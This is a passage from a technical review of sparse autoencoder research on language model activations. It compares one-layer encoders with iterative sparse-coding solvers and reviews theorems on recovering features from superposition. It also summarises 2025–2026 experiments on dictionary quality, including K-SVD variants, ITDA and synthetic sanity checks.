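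$$h \leftarrow \max\!\Big(0,\; h + \frac{r^\top D g}{\|Dg\|_2^2}\, g\Big).$$

The fraction is the value of $s$ that minimises $\|r - s\,Dg\|_2^2$. Step 3 takes almost no computation, because the algorithm has already computed these inner products to choose the atom. The number of rounds equals the desired L0. A code can have fewer active atoms if the algorithm picks the same one twice, but Smith found that this rarely happens.

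With the three atoms that stand 120 degrees apart in the plane, the encoder can miss an atom that is part of the input. For $x = d_1 + 0.4\,d_2$, an encoder with $W = D^\top$ and no bias computes $(0.8, -0.1, -0.7)$, and ReLU leaves only $(0.8, 0, 0)$. Gradient pursuit finds $d_2$ after subtracting $0.8\,d_1$ and reaches $(0.8, 0.3, 0)$, which cuts the squared error from 0.12 to 0.03. Its first two rounds are the same as those of matching pursuit. The two algorithms differ once they add a third atom, because gradient pursuit then adjusts the earlier coefficients as well.

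### What changed when Smith replaced the encoder

Smith measured the codes by *loss recovered*, the share of a language model's predictive ability that remains when reconstructions replace its activations. For example, replacing GPT-2 XL's activations with reconstructions from one SAE in the same update raised the model's loss from 2.88 to 3.06. Replacing them with zeros raised it above 10, so the SAE recovered about 97.5% of the loss.

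On a one-layer transformer, gradient pursuit generally recovered significantly more of the loss than the encoders did at the same L0. Smith saw similar results in larger models. As Smith acknowledged, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the encoders, because SAEs often have many tiny coefficients that raise L0 without improving the reconstruction much, whereas gradient pursuit tends to give every atom it selects a substantial coefficient.

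Using the same solver throughout also lets researchers compare dictionaries. Smith took dictionaries from SAEs trained with different L1 penalties and ran gradient pursuit on each, at a range of L0s. The best dictionary came from an SAE whose own encoder had an L0 of 99. It beat the dictionaries of sparser SAEs even when gradient pursuit could use only a few atoms per input.

Smith also kept the original encoders and set all but their largest coefficients to zero. With 20 active atoms per input, a dictionary trained with about 100 still did better than one trained with 20, so the effect doesn't seem to be specific to gradient pursuit. Smith suggested training SAEs with a higher L0 than seems best for interpretability and making the codes sparser afterwards. Perhaps a strong L1 penalty damages the dictionary by rewarding merged atoms, as in feature absorption, but Smith didn't test this explanation.

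A random dictionary of the same size performed very poorly, so a strong solver can't make just any dictionary score well, at least on this measure. By contrast, in Coates and Ng's image classification experiments, dictionaries of random noise did only a few points worse than learned ones.

Smith also compared the encoder's coefficients with those from gradient pursuit for one interpretable atom of an SAE with an L0 of about 40. The coefficients largely agreed where the atom was strongly active but were barely correlated where it was weakly active. The three-vector example has the same pattern, because interference of a given size matters more for a small coefficient. The encoder gives the strong atom 0.8 instead of 1, a fairly small error, but misses the weak atom entirely.

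It isn't clear which set of weak coefficients is better. Smith thought that weak activations might be mostly noise, in which case the two methods would have no reason to agree on them. Inspecting a few atoms by hand showed no obvious difference in interpretability. But the extra loss recovered shows that the encoder leaves something useful in the dictionary unused.

### Why one layer can't recover every sparse code

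Training can find encoder weights that avoid the problem for a single input like the one above, but not for all inputs at once. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that no one-layer encoder can recover every sparse code exactly when the dictionary has more atoms than the space has dimensions. They assume that the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, so a better algorithm could recover the codes.

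Their proof leaves out the encoder's bias, but a bias $b$ changes little. If the true code is $h$, the input is $x = Dh$ and the encoder computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ph + b), \qquad P = WD .$$

With $m$ atoms in $n$ dimensions, $P$ is an $m \times m$ matrix. But it first maps the code to $n$ dimensions and then back to $m$, so its rank is at most $n$. Suppose that the encoder recovers every non-negative code with one or two active atoms. Then:

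1. If only atom $i$ is active, with coefficient 1, the encoder must return 1 for it. This requires $P_{ii} + b_i = 1$.
2. If atom $j$ is also active with coefficient 1, the encoder must still return 1 for atom $i$. This requires $P_{ii} + P_{ij} + b_i = 1$, so $P_{ij} = 0$.
3. If only atom $j$ is active, the encoder must return 0 for atom $i$. Since $P_{ij} = 0$, this requires $b_i \le 0$, and therefore $P_{ii} = 1 - b_i \ge 1$.

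The off-diagonal entries of $P$ are therefore all zero, and the diagonal entries are all at least 1, so $P$ has rank $m$. But its rank can't exceed $n$, which is smaller than $m$. So the encoder must get some of these codes wrong.

ReLU removes negative interference on an inactive atom by setting it to zero, but interference between two active atoms remains because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. With $W = D^\top$, the three-vector example gives a $P$ with ones on the diagonal and $-0.5$ everywhere else. The encoder recovers every input made of one atom perfectly, since all the interference is negative. When $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both active, each lowers the other's coefficient. JumpReLU and TopK encoders have the same limitation, because they don't alter the values they keep.

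The theorem is a worst-case result about exact recovery, so a coefficient of 0.99 instead of 1 counts as a failure, and so does a single wrong code among billions. We can't infer from it how often an encoder fails or by how much.

Earlier theorems, including those by Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and by Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2019), were more favourable to autoencoders with one ReLU layer. O'Neill and colleagues explain that the results do not conflict, because the earlier theorems assume that codes come from a random distribution and typically that the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary. The earlier theorems also require only approximate recovery, or finding the right support with high probability. For example, an encoder that identifies all 40 active atoms of a typical input but gets each coefficient slightly wrong would succeed by the earlier standard and fail by the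 newer one.

### How many dimensions a linear read-out needs

It is more useful to ask how well one layer can do if small errors are acceptable. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked how many dimensions $n$ a network needs to store $m$ features so that a linear map recovers every coefficient to within $\varepsilon$. The error bound must hold for all inputs with up to $k$ active features and coefficients between $-1$ and $1$.

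The number grows with the square of $k$. If no two atoms have an inner product above $\mu$, then $k$ active atoms can together cause interference of up to $k\mu$. Keeping this below $\varepsilon$ requires $\mu < \varepsilon/k$. Random atoms achieve a coherence of $\mu$ in a space of roughly $\log m / \mu^2$ dimensions, and substituting $\varepsilon/k$ for $\mu$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{k^2 \log m}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

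Garg and colleagues also proved that no other arrangement can do much better, even if the encoder's vectors differ from the atoms. Their proof, like O'Neill and colleagues', uses the rank of $P$. Exact recovery makes $P$ diagonal and forces its rank to be $m$, but approximate recovery only makes $P$ close to the identity matrix, so its rank can be much lower, though not arbitrarily low.

Nonlinear methods such as basis pursuit need a number of dimensions that grows only in proportion to $k$. The last column of the table below takes a million features, of which 100 are active, and sets all constants to one:

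| Method of recovery | Growth of the number of dimensions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit, all inputs | $k \log(m/k)$ | 920 |
| Linear, all inputs, at least | $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$ | 20,000 |
| Linear, all inputs, enough | $k^2 \log m$ | 138,000 |
| Linear, a typical input, enough | $k \log m$ | 1,380 |

These figures illustrate how the requirements grow and are not estimates for a real model. The 20,000 is not a valid lower bound for this example, because the theorem behind it would require an error tolerance above 2.2, which is more than the range of the coefficients.

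Garg and colleagues show that, for features that are either on or off, adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear map doesn't remove the quadratic growth. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if a threshold separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it after the ReLU, some threshold also separates them before it. The encoder of a standard SAE therefore faces much the same limit as a linear probe.

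The last row of the table comes from Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*. Vompa drops the requirement that one dictionary work for every possible support. Instead, the active set is fixed first, and the atoms then point in random directions. The interference from different atoms mostly cancels. Without noise, all coefficients are within $\varepsilon$ of their true values with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

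$$n \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

The constants matter a good deal in practice. For the same example, with an error tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, this formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. The corresponding formula in Garg and colleagues' proof for all inputs gives about 2.6 million, more than one dimension per feature. So we should not expect a language model to have a linear read-out that is guaranteed to work for every combination of its features, but one that works on most inputs is far more plausible.

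Even that depends on the atoms having unrelated directions, and the directions for features such as "Christmas" and "December" may be related. Vompa concedes that the theorem doesn't cover dictionaries with related directions, and that the theorem's connection to how language models work remains speculative.

### The gap on artificial data

O'Neill and colleagues also measured how much worse one-layer encoders do in practice. They compared an ordinary SAE with iterative methods and with an MLP encoder, which has at least one extra hidden layer. They generated the data from 16 random atoms in 8 dimensions, with exactly three active in each input. Because they knew the true atoms and codes, they could use MCC to score how well each method recovered them.

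In the first experiment, they trained the encoders to predict the true codes from the inputs, without using the dictionary. The best MLP reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder, which stopped improving early. The gap was slightly larger in a bigger version of the experiment with 1,000 atoms, 200 dimensions, 20 active atoms and 500,000 inputs. In that version, the MLPs overtook the one-layer encoder after a total of about $3 \times 10^{14}$ arithmetic operations, whatever their width.

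The second experiment fixed the true dictionary and trained the encoders to reconstruct the inputs. This comes closest to isolating the encoder in an SAE. The MLPs again did better, with an MCC nearly 10% higher than the SAE's. Inference-time optimisation, starting from the SAE's codes, reached the highest MCC. This was still only around 0.75, even though a random dictionary of this size uniquely determines codes with three active atoms. O'Neill and colleagues used simple gradient descent for this step and think that matching pursuit might have done better.

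In the third experiment, the methods also had to learn the dictionary. Sparse coding, which optimised the codes for each input during training, recovered the codes over 10% better than the other methods. Sparse coding and the MLPs also learned dictionaries that were about 10% better than the SAE's. With the SAE's dictionary, inference-time optimisation did no better than an SAE, although a good solver had helped when the dictionary was right. This fits with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' view that much of the problem lies in the dictionary.

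These results mostly held when O'Neill and colleagues varied the data. Sparse coding beat the SAE for nearly all the numbers of atoms, dimensions and active atoms they tried, and its lead was larger where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible. They also made some atoms much more common than others, as features in language probably are. All the methods then did worse at learning the dictionary and the codes together, and sparse coding's lead shrank.

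The artificial data were still simple in other ways, since every input had the same number of active atoms and, apart from these differences in frequency, the atoms were active independently. The tests also didn't include TopK and JumpReLU encoders, which don't shrink coefficients as an L1 penalty does, so the gap for current SAEs may be smaller.

### GPT-2 and the case for a weak encoder

Nobody knows the true codes in a language model, so O'Neill and colleagues compared methods by interpretability instead. They trained three methods on layer 9 activations from GPT-2 Small, taken over 406 million tokens. Each method used a dictionary of 16,896 atoms for the 768-dimensional activations. The iterative method was the locally competitive algorithm, run for 100 steps on each batch.

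For 500 random atoms per method, GPT-4o wrote a description based on the ten tokens that activated the atom most and on how the atom affects the model's predictions. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the description to identify which new examples activated the atom, and the F1 of its answers was the atom's score.

| Encoder | Normalised squared error | L0 | Dead atoms | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
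| One layer (SAE) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Locally competitive algorithm | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder had the lowest error, a lower L0 than the SAE and by far the most interpretable atoms. This counts against the worry that a stronger encoder would find unnatural features. Bricken and colleagues had preferred a weak encoder partly because an iterative solver might recover features that the network can't access. O'Neill and colleagues consider this restriction too tight, since a transformer computes its activations through many attention and MLP layers.

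I would put limited weight on the comparison, however.

Each method learned its own dictionary, so the scores depend on the atoms as well as the codes. The L0s also differ by almost a factor of two. The descriptions came from each atom's strongest activations, but Smith found that encoders and solvers disagree mainly about weak activations.

The result for the iterative method is even harder to interpret. The method is the kind of solver Bricken and colleagues had in mind, and its atoms were no more interpretable than the SAE's. O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised their implementation for an experiment of this size, and its low score probably comes from poor training. If so, the experiment provides little evidence for or against iterative coding. They also have no explanation for why the MLP scored higher than the SAE. The MLP is also an amortised encoder, so its higher score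 is evidence against using a single layer, but not against amortisation.

A high interpretability score also doesn't show that the network uses a feature, which was the original concern. Smith partly answered this by pointing out that the concern applies less to inference-time optimisation, because the atoms still come from an SAE and only the coefficients change. Vompa gives another partial answer, citing a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that transformers can carry out iterative algorithms similar to learned ISTA, so a network may be able to recover over several layers what a single layer can't.

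### Building the solver into the SAE

One could also use a better solver during training, not only afterwards, so that the dictionary adapts to it. The matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) of Costa and colleagues does this. Its encoder has no weights of its own and runs matching pursuit on the dictionary, while training adjusts the atoms by gradient descent through all the pursuit steps.

On handwritten digits, the atoms that MP-SAE picked first tended to have large coefficients and look like whole digits. Later atoms added individual pen strokes. The companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), examines whether this kind of encoder suits concepts arranged in a hierarchy, such as "dog" and "poodle".

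Its first test used 20 artificial atoms. Eleven were parents, and three of those had three children each. Children were perpendicular to their parents, but siblings could overlap. When the overlap was small, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs tilted the child atoms towards their parents, as in feature absorption. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct inputs from the first part of its dictionary alone as well as from the whole. It kept parents and children apart but gave siblings negative inner products that the true atoms didn't have. Only MP-SAE recovered both relationships at this level of overlap, and it also failed when siblings overlapped a lot.

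MP-SAE probably benefits from subtracting each selected atom's contribution before it selects the next. After it subtracts a parent's contribution, the residual is perpendicular to that parent, so the next atom is trained to fit only what the parent left unexplained. But matching pursuit doesn't rule out absorption. In the earlier example, $g = (1, 0)$ is the direction for words that start with "s", and $a = (0.707, 0.707)$ is a merged atom for "short". Given the activation $(1, 1)$, matching pursuit picks $a$ first and leaves no residual, so it never selects $g$.

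On four vision models, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the other SAEs at the same L0. Each further step can only reduce its error, so users can choose the number of active atoms after training. A TopK SAE, by contrast, may reconstruct worse with more active atoms than it used in training.

Another test used image and caption activations from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space. Standard SAEs mostly learned atoms for either images or captions, while many MP-SAE atoms responded to both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* doesn't claim that MP-SAE is better than other SAEs in general. It predicts that matching pursuit will do worse where concepts don't form a hierarchy, and notes that a greedy algorithm may be brittle when there is a lot of noise.

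Vompa compared MP-SAE with IHT-SAE, another iterative design, which starts from the code of a TopK encoder and improves it in rounds. Each round uses the residual to adjust all the coefficients together, then keeps only the largest. Unlike matching pursuit, IHT-SAE can drop an atom it chose earlier, and the number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of active atoms.

Vompa trained each design with 32 active atoms on activations from CLIP and from Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. The loss columns give the increase in the model's loss when reconstructions replace its activations:

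| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, variance explained | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 70.0% | 0.056 | 99.9% | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 75.1% | 0.029 | 99.9% | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 75.8% | 0.026 | 99.9% | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 99.9% | 0.041 |

On CLIP, both iterative designs cut the added loss by about half or more. On Qwen3-4B, only matching pursuit helped, and 16 rounds of IHT added more loss than a single pass. Vompa attributes this to the language model's coefficients, a few of which are very large while the rest fall off steeply. That pattern suits an algorithm that removes the largest contribution before looking for smaller ones. The few very large values are probably also why the explained variance is nearly identical in all four rows while the added loss differs threefold.

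The gains require more computation. One round of IHT takes about as much as a full pass through the TopK SAE, and 32 steps of matching pursuit take the same amount as 16 rounds of IHT. Vompa's training runs were short, at 10,000 steps, and the text for Qwen3-4B came from a collection of simple children's stories. Like the GPT-2 comparison, these experiments trained a new dictionary for every design, so they show that SAEs with iterative encoders can work better as a whole, but not how much of the improvement is due to better codes.

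### Absorption and dead atoms

The tests so far mostly concern reconstruction and the recovery of known codes. In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) argue that the shared encoder also causes several familiar defects of SAEs, including feature absorption, the splitting of one feature across several atoms, dead atoms, and "dense" atoms that are active on a large share of inputs. They tracked these defects during training and found that greater sparsity typically made several of them worse.

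To test the encoder's role, Sun and colleagues relied less on amortised inference. In a semi-amortised method, the encoder gives a first estimate of each input's code, and a solver then improves it. A non-amortised method solves for each code from scratch. Both kinds of method significantly reduced the defects.

An atom may be dead because the encoder never activates it, even though its direction would be useful, whereas a solver can select any atom that matches the residual. In the GPT-2 experiment, the locally competitive algorithm had no dead atoms, while the MLP encoder had twice as many as the SAE. However, the comparison is biased toward the locally competitive algorithm because none of its coefficients were exactly zero.

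Absorption is less straightforward because the sparsity objective can favour it even when every code is optimal. *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls it a likely consequence of the SAE's sparsity loss. Both explanations can be true if absorption can affect the encoder and the dictionary to different degrees.

Suppose the encoder has stopped activating $g$ on "short", but the atom for "short" has tilted only part of the way towards $g$, to $(0.447, 0.894)$. The exact code for the activation $(1, 1)$ is then $(0.5, 1.12)$, so a solver would activate $g$ again. If the atom has tilted all the way to $a$, the exact code is $(0, 1.41)$, and $g$ stays inactive however good the solver is. Better inference can therefore undo absorption in the encoder, but not in a dictionary that has absorbed the feature.

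Optimising every code separately takes a lot of computation, so Sun and colleagues also propose a compromise, LocA-SAE. It groups related atoms using a measure called angular variance, and makes amortisation local to the groups instead of relying on one global encoder. They aim to avoid some of the defects without running a solver on every input.

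## Testing the dictionary, 2025 to 2026

A solver can only combine the atoms in its dictionary. If training produced poor atoms, better codes may still lower the reconstruction error, but they can't show which features the network represents. To test SAE dictionaries, researchers have compared them with dictionaries from other algorithms, with the true atoms of artificial data, and with random vectors.

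### Making K-SVD fast enough

K-SVD is a natural alternative to SAE training because it learns a dictionary without an encoder. The original algorithm is far too slow for language models, but *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026) speeds up both of its steps.

For the coding step they use matching pursuit, which needs the inner product of the residual with every atom in every round. They avoid recomputing these products from scratch. After the algorithm subtracts atom $d_j$, the new products are

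$$D^\top r_{\text{new}} = D^\top r - (d_j^\top r)\, D^\top d_j .$$

The vector $D^\top d_j$ is a column of $D^\top D$, which is the same for all inputs, so the algorithm computes that matrix once and stores it. For the earlier three atoms, 120 degrees apart in the plane, and the input $d_1 + 0.4\,d_2$, the atoms' inner products with the input start at $(0.8, -0.1, -0.7)$. The stored column for $d_1$ is $(1, -0.5, -0.5)$. Subtracting 0.8 times this column gives the updated products, $(0, 0.3, -0.3)$, without another multiplication by the dictionary.

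K-SVD updates the dictionary one atom at a time. DB-KSVD updates a group of atoms in parallel, one per worker, and shares the results before starting the next group. Atoms in the same group don't account for each other's changes, so the result isn't exactly the same as K-SVD's, but Valentin and colleagues found that this barely slowed convergence. For each atom, K-SVD also needs the main direction of the residuals of all inputs that use it. DB-KSVD computes this direction from a matrix whose size depends on the dimension of the activations, not on the number of inputs. It also processes the data in batches of 65,536.

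DB-KSVD took about 8 minutes to process 2.6 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, using a dictionary of 4,096 atoms with 20 active per input. Valentin and colleagues estimate that the original algorithm would have taken over 30 days.

On SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs, DB-KSVD dictionaries beat ordinary ReLU SAEs on nearly every measure except automated interpretability, a score based on a language model's descriptions of the atoms. They also came close to newer SAE designs, again except on interpretability.

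The low interpretability scores may come from high coherence. DB-KSVD learned a noticeable number of near-duplicate atoms, especially when few atoms were active. Valentin and colleagues then split the dictionary into groups, as in a Matryoshka SAE, and fitted each group to what the earlier groups had left unexplained. Coherence fell, and interpretability and absorption improved, though the dictionary preserved slightly less of the model's predictive ability. The weakness may also be specific to language models. On activations from the vision model DINOv2-B, DB-KSVD scored 0.802 on interpretability, compared with 0.797 for the SAE.

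Valentin and colleagues suggest that two different algorithms reach similar scores because both are close to the best possible result. The scores could also be similar because both algorithms are designed to reconstruct accurately from few atoms, so they would share any fault of that objective, such as its preference for absorbed features. Or the benchmark may not be sensitive enough to separate a good dictionary from a mediocre one. The comparison also tests the codes as well as the dictionaries, since DB-KSVD's codes come from matching pursuit and the SAE's from its encoder.

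### Stored activations as atoms

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, did without optimising the atoms at all. Their atoms are activation vectors recorded from the language model:

1. Start with a dictionary of some common activations.
2. Reconstruct each new activation from the current dictionary with matching pursuit.
3. If the squared error exceeds a threshold, scale the activation to length one and add it to the dictionary.

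A lower threshold produces a larger dictionary. The method performed best after 1.2 million tokens and took about 1% as long as the SAEs in the comparison, which had trained on hundreds of millions of tokens. This made it practical for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters.

On Pythia models, ITDA generally preserved their predictions better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it did much worse than SAEs. Leask and colleagues don't recommend ITDA where trained SAEs are available.

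Each atom is labeled with the text and token it was recorded from. One atom in the dictionary for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was recorded from the word "surprising" and responds to expressions of surprise. Another was recorded from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help and responds to offers of help to students, which can't be guessed from the token alone.

An activation contains every feature present on its token, so a stored activation is usually a mixture. In the earlier example of absorption, ITDA would store the merged atom for "short" immediately, because the activation on that word is the sum of the two features. Such atoms can outperform those of a ReLU SAE, which suggests that good reconstruction doesn't require one atom per feature. Coates and Ng similarly found in 2011 that random image patches worked almost as well as learned atoms for classification. Part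 of ITDA's advantage over ReLU SAEs may come from matching pursuit, which has no L1 penalty to shrink its coefficients.

### Familiar concepts in new combinations

These comparisons can't show whether any of the dictionaries is right, because nobody knows a language model's true features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore made artificial data from known atoms. They also asked whether a method can identify concepts from its training data when they appear in new combinations.

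The smallest example has three concepts, two of them active at a time. The training data contain concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. The task is to decide whether the coefficient of concept 1 is above 0.5.

The three atoms in the plane show why this is hard for a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained directly on the activations. Let $w = (1,\ 0.577)$. Its inner products with $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are 1, 0 and $-1$, so

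$$w^\top x = h_1 - h_3 .$$

In the training data, concepts 1 and 3 never occur together, so the rule $w^\top x > 0.5$ is always right. But if $h_1 = 0.9$ and $h_3 = 0.6$, then $w^\top x = 0.3$, and the probe misses concept 1. When both coefficients are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it misses three quarters of the cases where $h_1$ exceeds 0.5. Sparse approximation with the true atoms avoids these mistakes, because $(0.9, 0, 0.6)$ is the sparsest non-negative code for the example input.

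A larger encoder didn't solve the problem. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' three-concept example, an extra encoder layer made the SAE's codes nearly perfect for familiar combinations, but for the new combination the SAE still activated only pairs of concepts that had occurred together in training. An encoder can thus have almost no amortisation gap on its training data and a large one on new combinations.

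Their main experiments used 10 active concepts and between 50 and 10,000 atoms. In training, concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list, and in the test only with concepts from the second half. The concepts in the second half did occur in training, but without concept 1. Four of the methods differ only in where the dictionary and the codes come from. The last column gives the typical mean correlation coefficient (MCC) with the true codes:

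| Method | Dictionary | Codes | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISTA with the true dictionary | true atoms | FISTA | 0.95 or more |
| SAE | SAE training | SAE encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| SAE with its encoder replaced | SAE training | FISTA | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Classical dictionary learning | alternating updates | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95, but about 0.3 with 10,000 atoms |

FISTA with the true dictionary also gave the correct answer about concept 1 in about 97% of the new combinations, so the inputs contained enough information. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the SAE's dictionary is the bottleneck, since replacing it changed the results a lot while replacing the encoder changed little. The learned atoms had about the right length but pointed in the wrong directions.

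Adjusting FISTA's sparsity penalty helped somewhat. With 5,000 atoms, FISTA reached an MCC of up to about 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the SAE's own encoder on the same dictionaries. Even 0.4 was far below the result with the true atoms.

### Were the SAEs and the data adequate?

In the experiments with 100 atoms, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of the dictionary on each input, although only 10 atoms were truly active. Their sparsity penalty had a weight of 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for FISTA. Without a strong enough penalty, the objective does not favour the true atoms over other dictionaries that reconstruct the data equally well. So the poor atoms these two designs learned may reflect bad settings more than a general failure of SAE training.

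TopK can't have this problem because it always enforces the chosen number of active atoms. With 100 atoms, its learned atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on its dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on the new combinations. In another experiment with the same number of atoms, the TopK encoder's own codes reached only about 0.35 to 0.45, even on familiar combinations. The encoder therefore seems to have been weaker than the dictionary for TopK at this size.

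TopK lost its advantage in larger dictionaries. With 5,000 atoms, only about 3% of the atoms it activated were correct. This is hard to reconcile with a caption in the paper, which gives the similarity of TopK's atoms to the true ones as above 0.9 at every size. Classical dictionary learning also failed here, as its atoms had a similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues see this as evidence that dictionary learning doesn't scale, but all of these experiments used 5,000 training inputs. With 5,000 atoms or more, a dictionary can store every input as an atom, and the L1 penalty can even be lower when it does. If an input combines 10 nearly perpendicular atoms of length one, with coefficients spread evenly between 0 and 1, its true code has an average L1 norm of 5. The stored input needs only one coefficient, equal to the input's length of about 1.8. No algorithm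 that minimises this objective could be expected to find the true atoms from so few inputs. Whether dictionary learning works with 5,000 atoms and millions of inputs is still an open question.

With 100 atoms, increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 1,000 raised the MCC of classical dictionary learning from about 0.5 to 0.98. The SAEs hardly improved, even with 100,000 inputs, and the JumpReLU SAE's MCC fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. A shortage of data therefore doesn't explain the SAEs' failure at this size, although bad settings might.

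### Small gains on real models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran classical dictionary learning on real activations. A classifier had to use each method's codes to sort texts in eight data sets, for example by profession, product rating or programming language. These are the average accuracies:

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
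| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Classical dictionary learning with FISTA | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, the classical method beat the TopK SAE on all eight data sets and beat raw activations on six. These margins are small. The lead over raw activations on Pythia is 0.17 percentage points, about the same as the variation between runs. The Pythia dictionaries were also learned from only 50,000 tokens, while SAEs are normally trained on hundreds of millions.

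This test includes no new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark for natural text withholds them. It also can't separate the effect of good atoms from that of good codes. A classifier with access to thousands of coefficients can do well even if no single atom means anything. The main result is that solving for each code separately is feasible with 16,384 atoms and doesn't make the codes less useful.

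### Better reconstruction with the wrong atoms

FISTA helped little here, although Smith had found that a better solver preserved more of a language model's predictive ability with the same SAE dictionary. The results differ because Smith measured how well the codes reconstruct activations, judged by the model's loss, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how closely the codes match the true ones.

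Suppose the true atoms are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, but an SAE has learned $(0.707, 0.707)$ and $(0.707, -0.707)$. Given the input $(1, 0)$, its encoder activates only the first learned atom, with a coefficient of 0.707. The reconstruction is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the squared error is 0.5. A solver would add the second atom with the same coefficient, which reduces the error to zero. But the code then spreads one true feature over two atoms, neither of which points in the feature's direction.

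A better solver can therefore improve reconstruction with almost any dictionary, but it can recover the true codes only if the atoms are roughly right. This matches O'Neill and colleagues' results on artificial data, where a solver helped with the true dictionary but not with an SAE's.

For language models, Smith's result therefore has two possible explanations. The solver may have lowered the loss by finding more of the features that were present, or by finding combinations of atoms that don't correspond to features.

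### Recovering 3,200 known atoms

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAE training on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, a ratio of 32 to 1 that is common in large SAEs. They made each atom active independently, with an average of 20 active per input. They trained SAEs with the correct number of atoms and the correct L0.

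| Design | Atoms recovered, all equally common | Atoms recovered, very unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7% to 9% |

In the equal-frequency test, only 3 of the 3,200 true atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom of the BatchTopK SAE. Yet the three failing designs explained about 67% of the variance in the data. With unequal frequencies, which are more realistic, all four designs explained about 71%, although TopK recovered around five times as many atoms as the others. All four mainly found the most common atoms.

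Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because its strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. TopK was also the exception in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments. But BatchTopK doesn't always fail, since it did as well as TopK on Tang and colleagues' benchmark.

The test is harder than it looks. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how many dimensions FISTA needs to recover codes when it has the true dictionary. The change from failure to success came at about

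$$\frac{n}{m} \approx 2\,\frac{k}{m}\,\ln\frac{m}{k} .$$

With $k = 20$ and $m = 3{,}200$, the right-hand side is 0.063, but the test has only $100/3{,}200 = 0.031$ dimensions per atom. Meeting the threshold would take about 200 dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured this threshold only for 50 to 200 atoms, so it may not be exact for 3,200. The older formula for large random dictionaries also puts the limit below 20 active atoms, at about 14. An L1 solver would therefore probably fail to recover the codes even with the true dictionary.

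The task is harder still for one-pass encoders. Suppose an encoder uses the true atoms as its weights and keeps the 20 largest inner products. An active atom's inner product averages about 1, while interference from the active atoms gives inactive ones inner products that are typically about 0.45 in size. With over 3,000 inactive atoms, many of their inner products exceed 1 by chance. By a rough calculation, only about 7 of the 20 selected atoms would be correct.

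Learning an atom doesn't require a correct code for every input. The inputs on which an atom is selected contain it far more often than they would by chance, and the interference from other atoms averages out over many inputs. This is probably how TopK found nearly all the atoms even though most of its codes were wrong. An SAE can therefore have an excellent dictionary but poor codes.

The difficulty of recovering the codes doesn't explain the poor results of the other three designs, because TopK showed that the atoms could be learned. But it does limit the comparison with real SAEs. An SAE with 73,728 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, 160 of them active, has 0.031 dimensions per atom, which is above the corresponding threshold of 0.027. If the network had that many features, recovery would be barely possible, whereas in the artificial test it was not.

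Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. TopK again came closest to the true atoms. With 20 active atoms, its average best cosine similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. The four designs ranked in the same order by explained variance, from 90% for TopK to 77% for Matryoshka. Reconstruction is therefore some guide to which dictionary is better, although a high value doesn't show that the atoms are right.

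### Random atoms on real activations

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues reversed the question. If an SAE's scores show that it has learned real features, an SAE that is prevented from learning them should score much worse. They trained three restricted versions:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the atoms stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each atom may move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
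- With a *frozen encoder*, the encoder's vectors stay random, while its thresholds and the atoms are learned.

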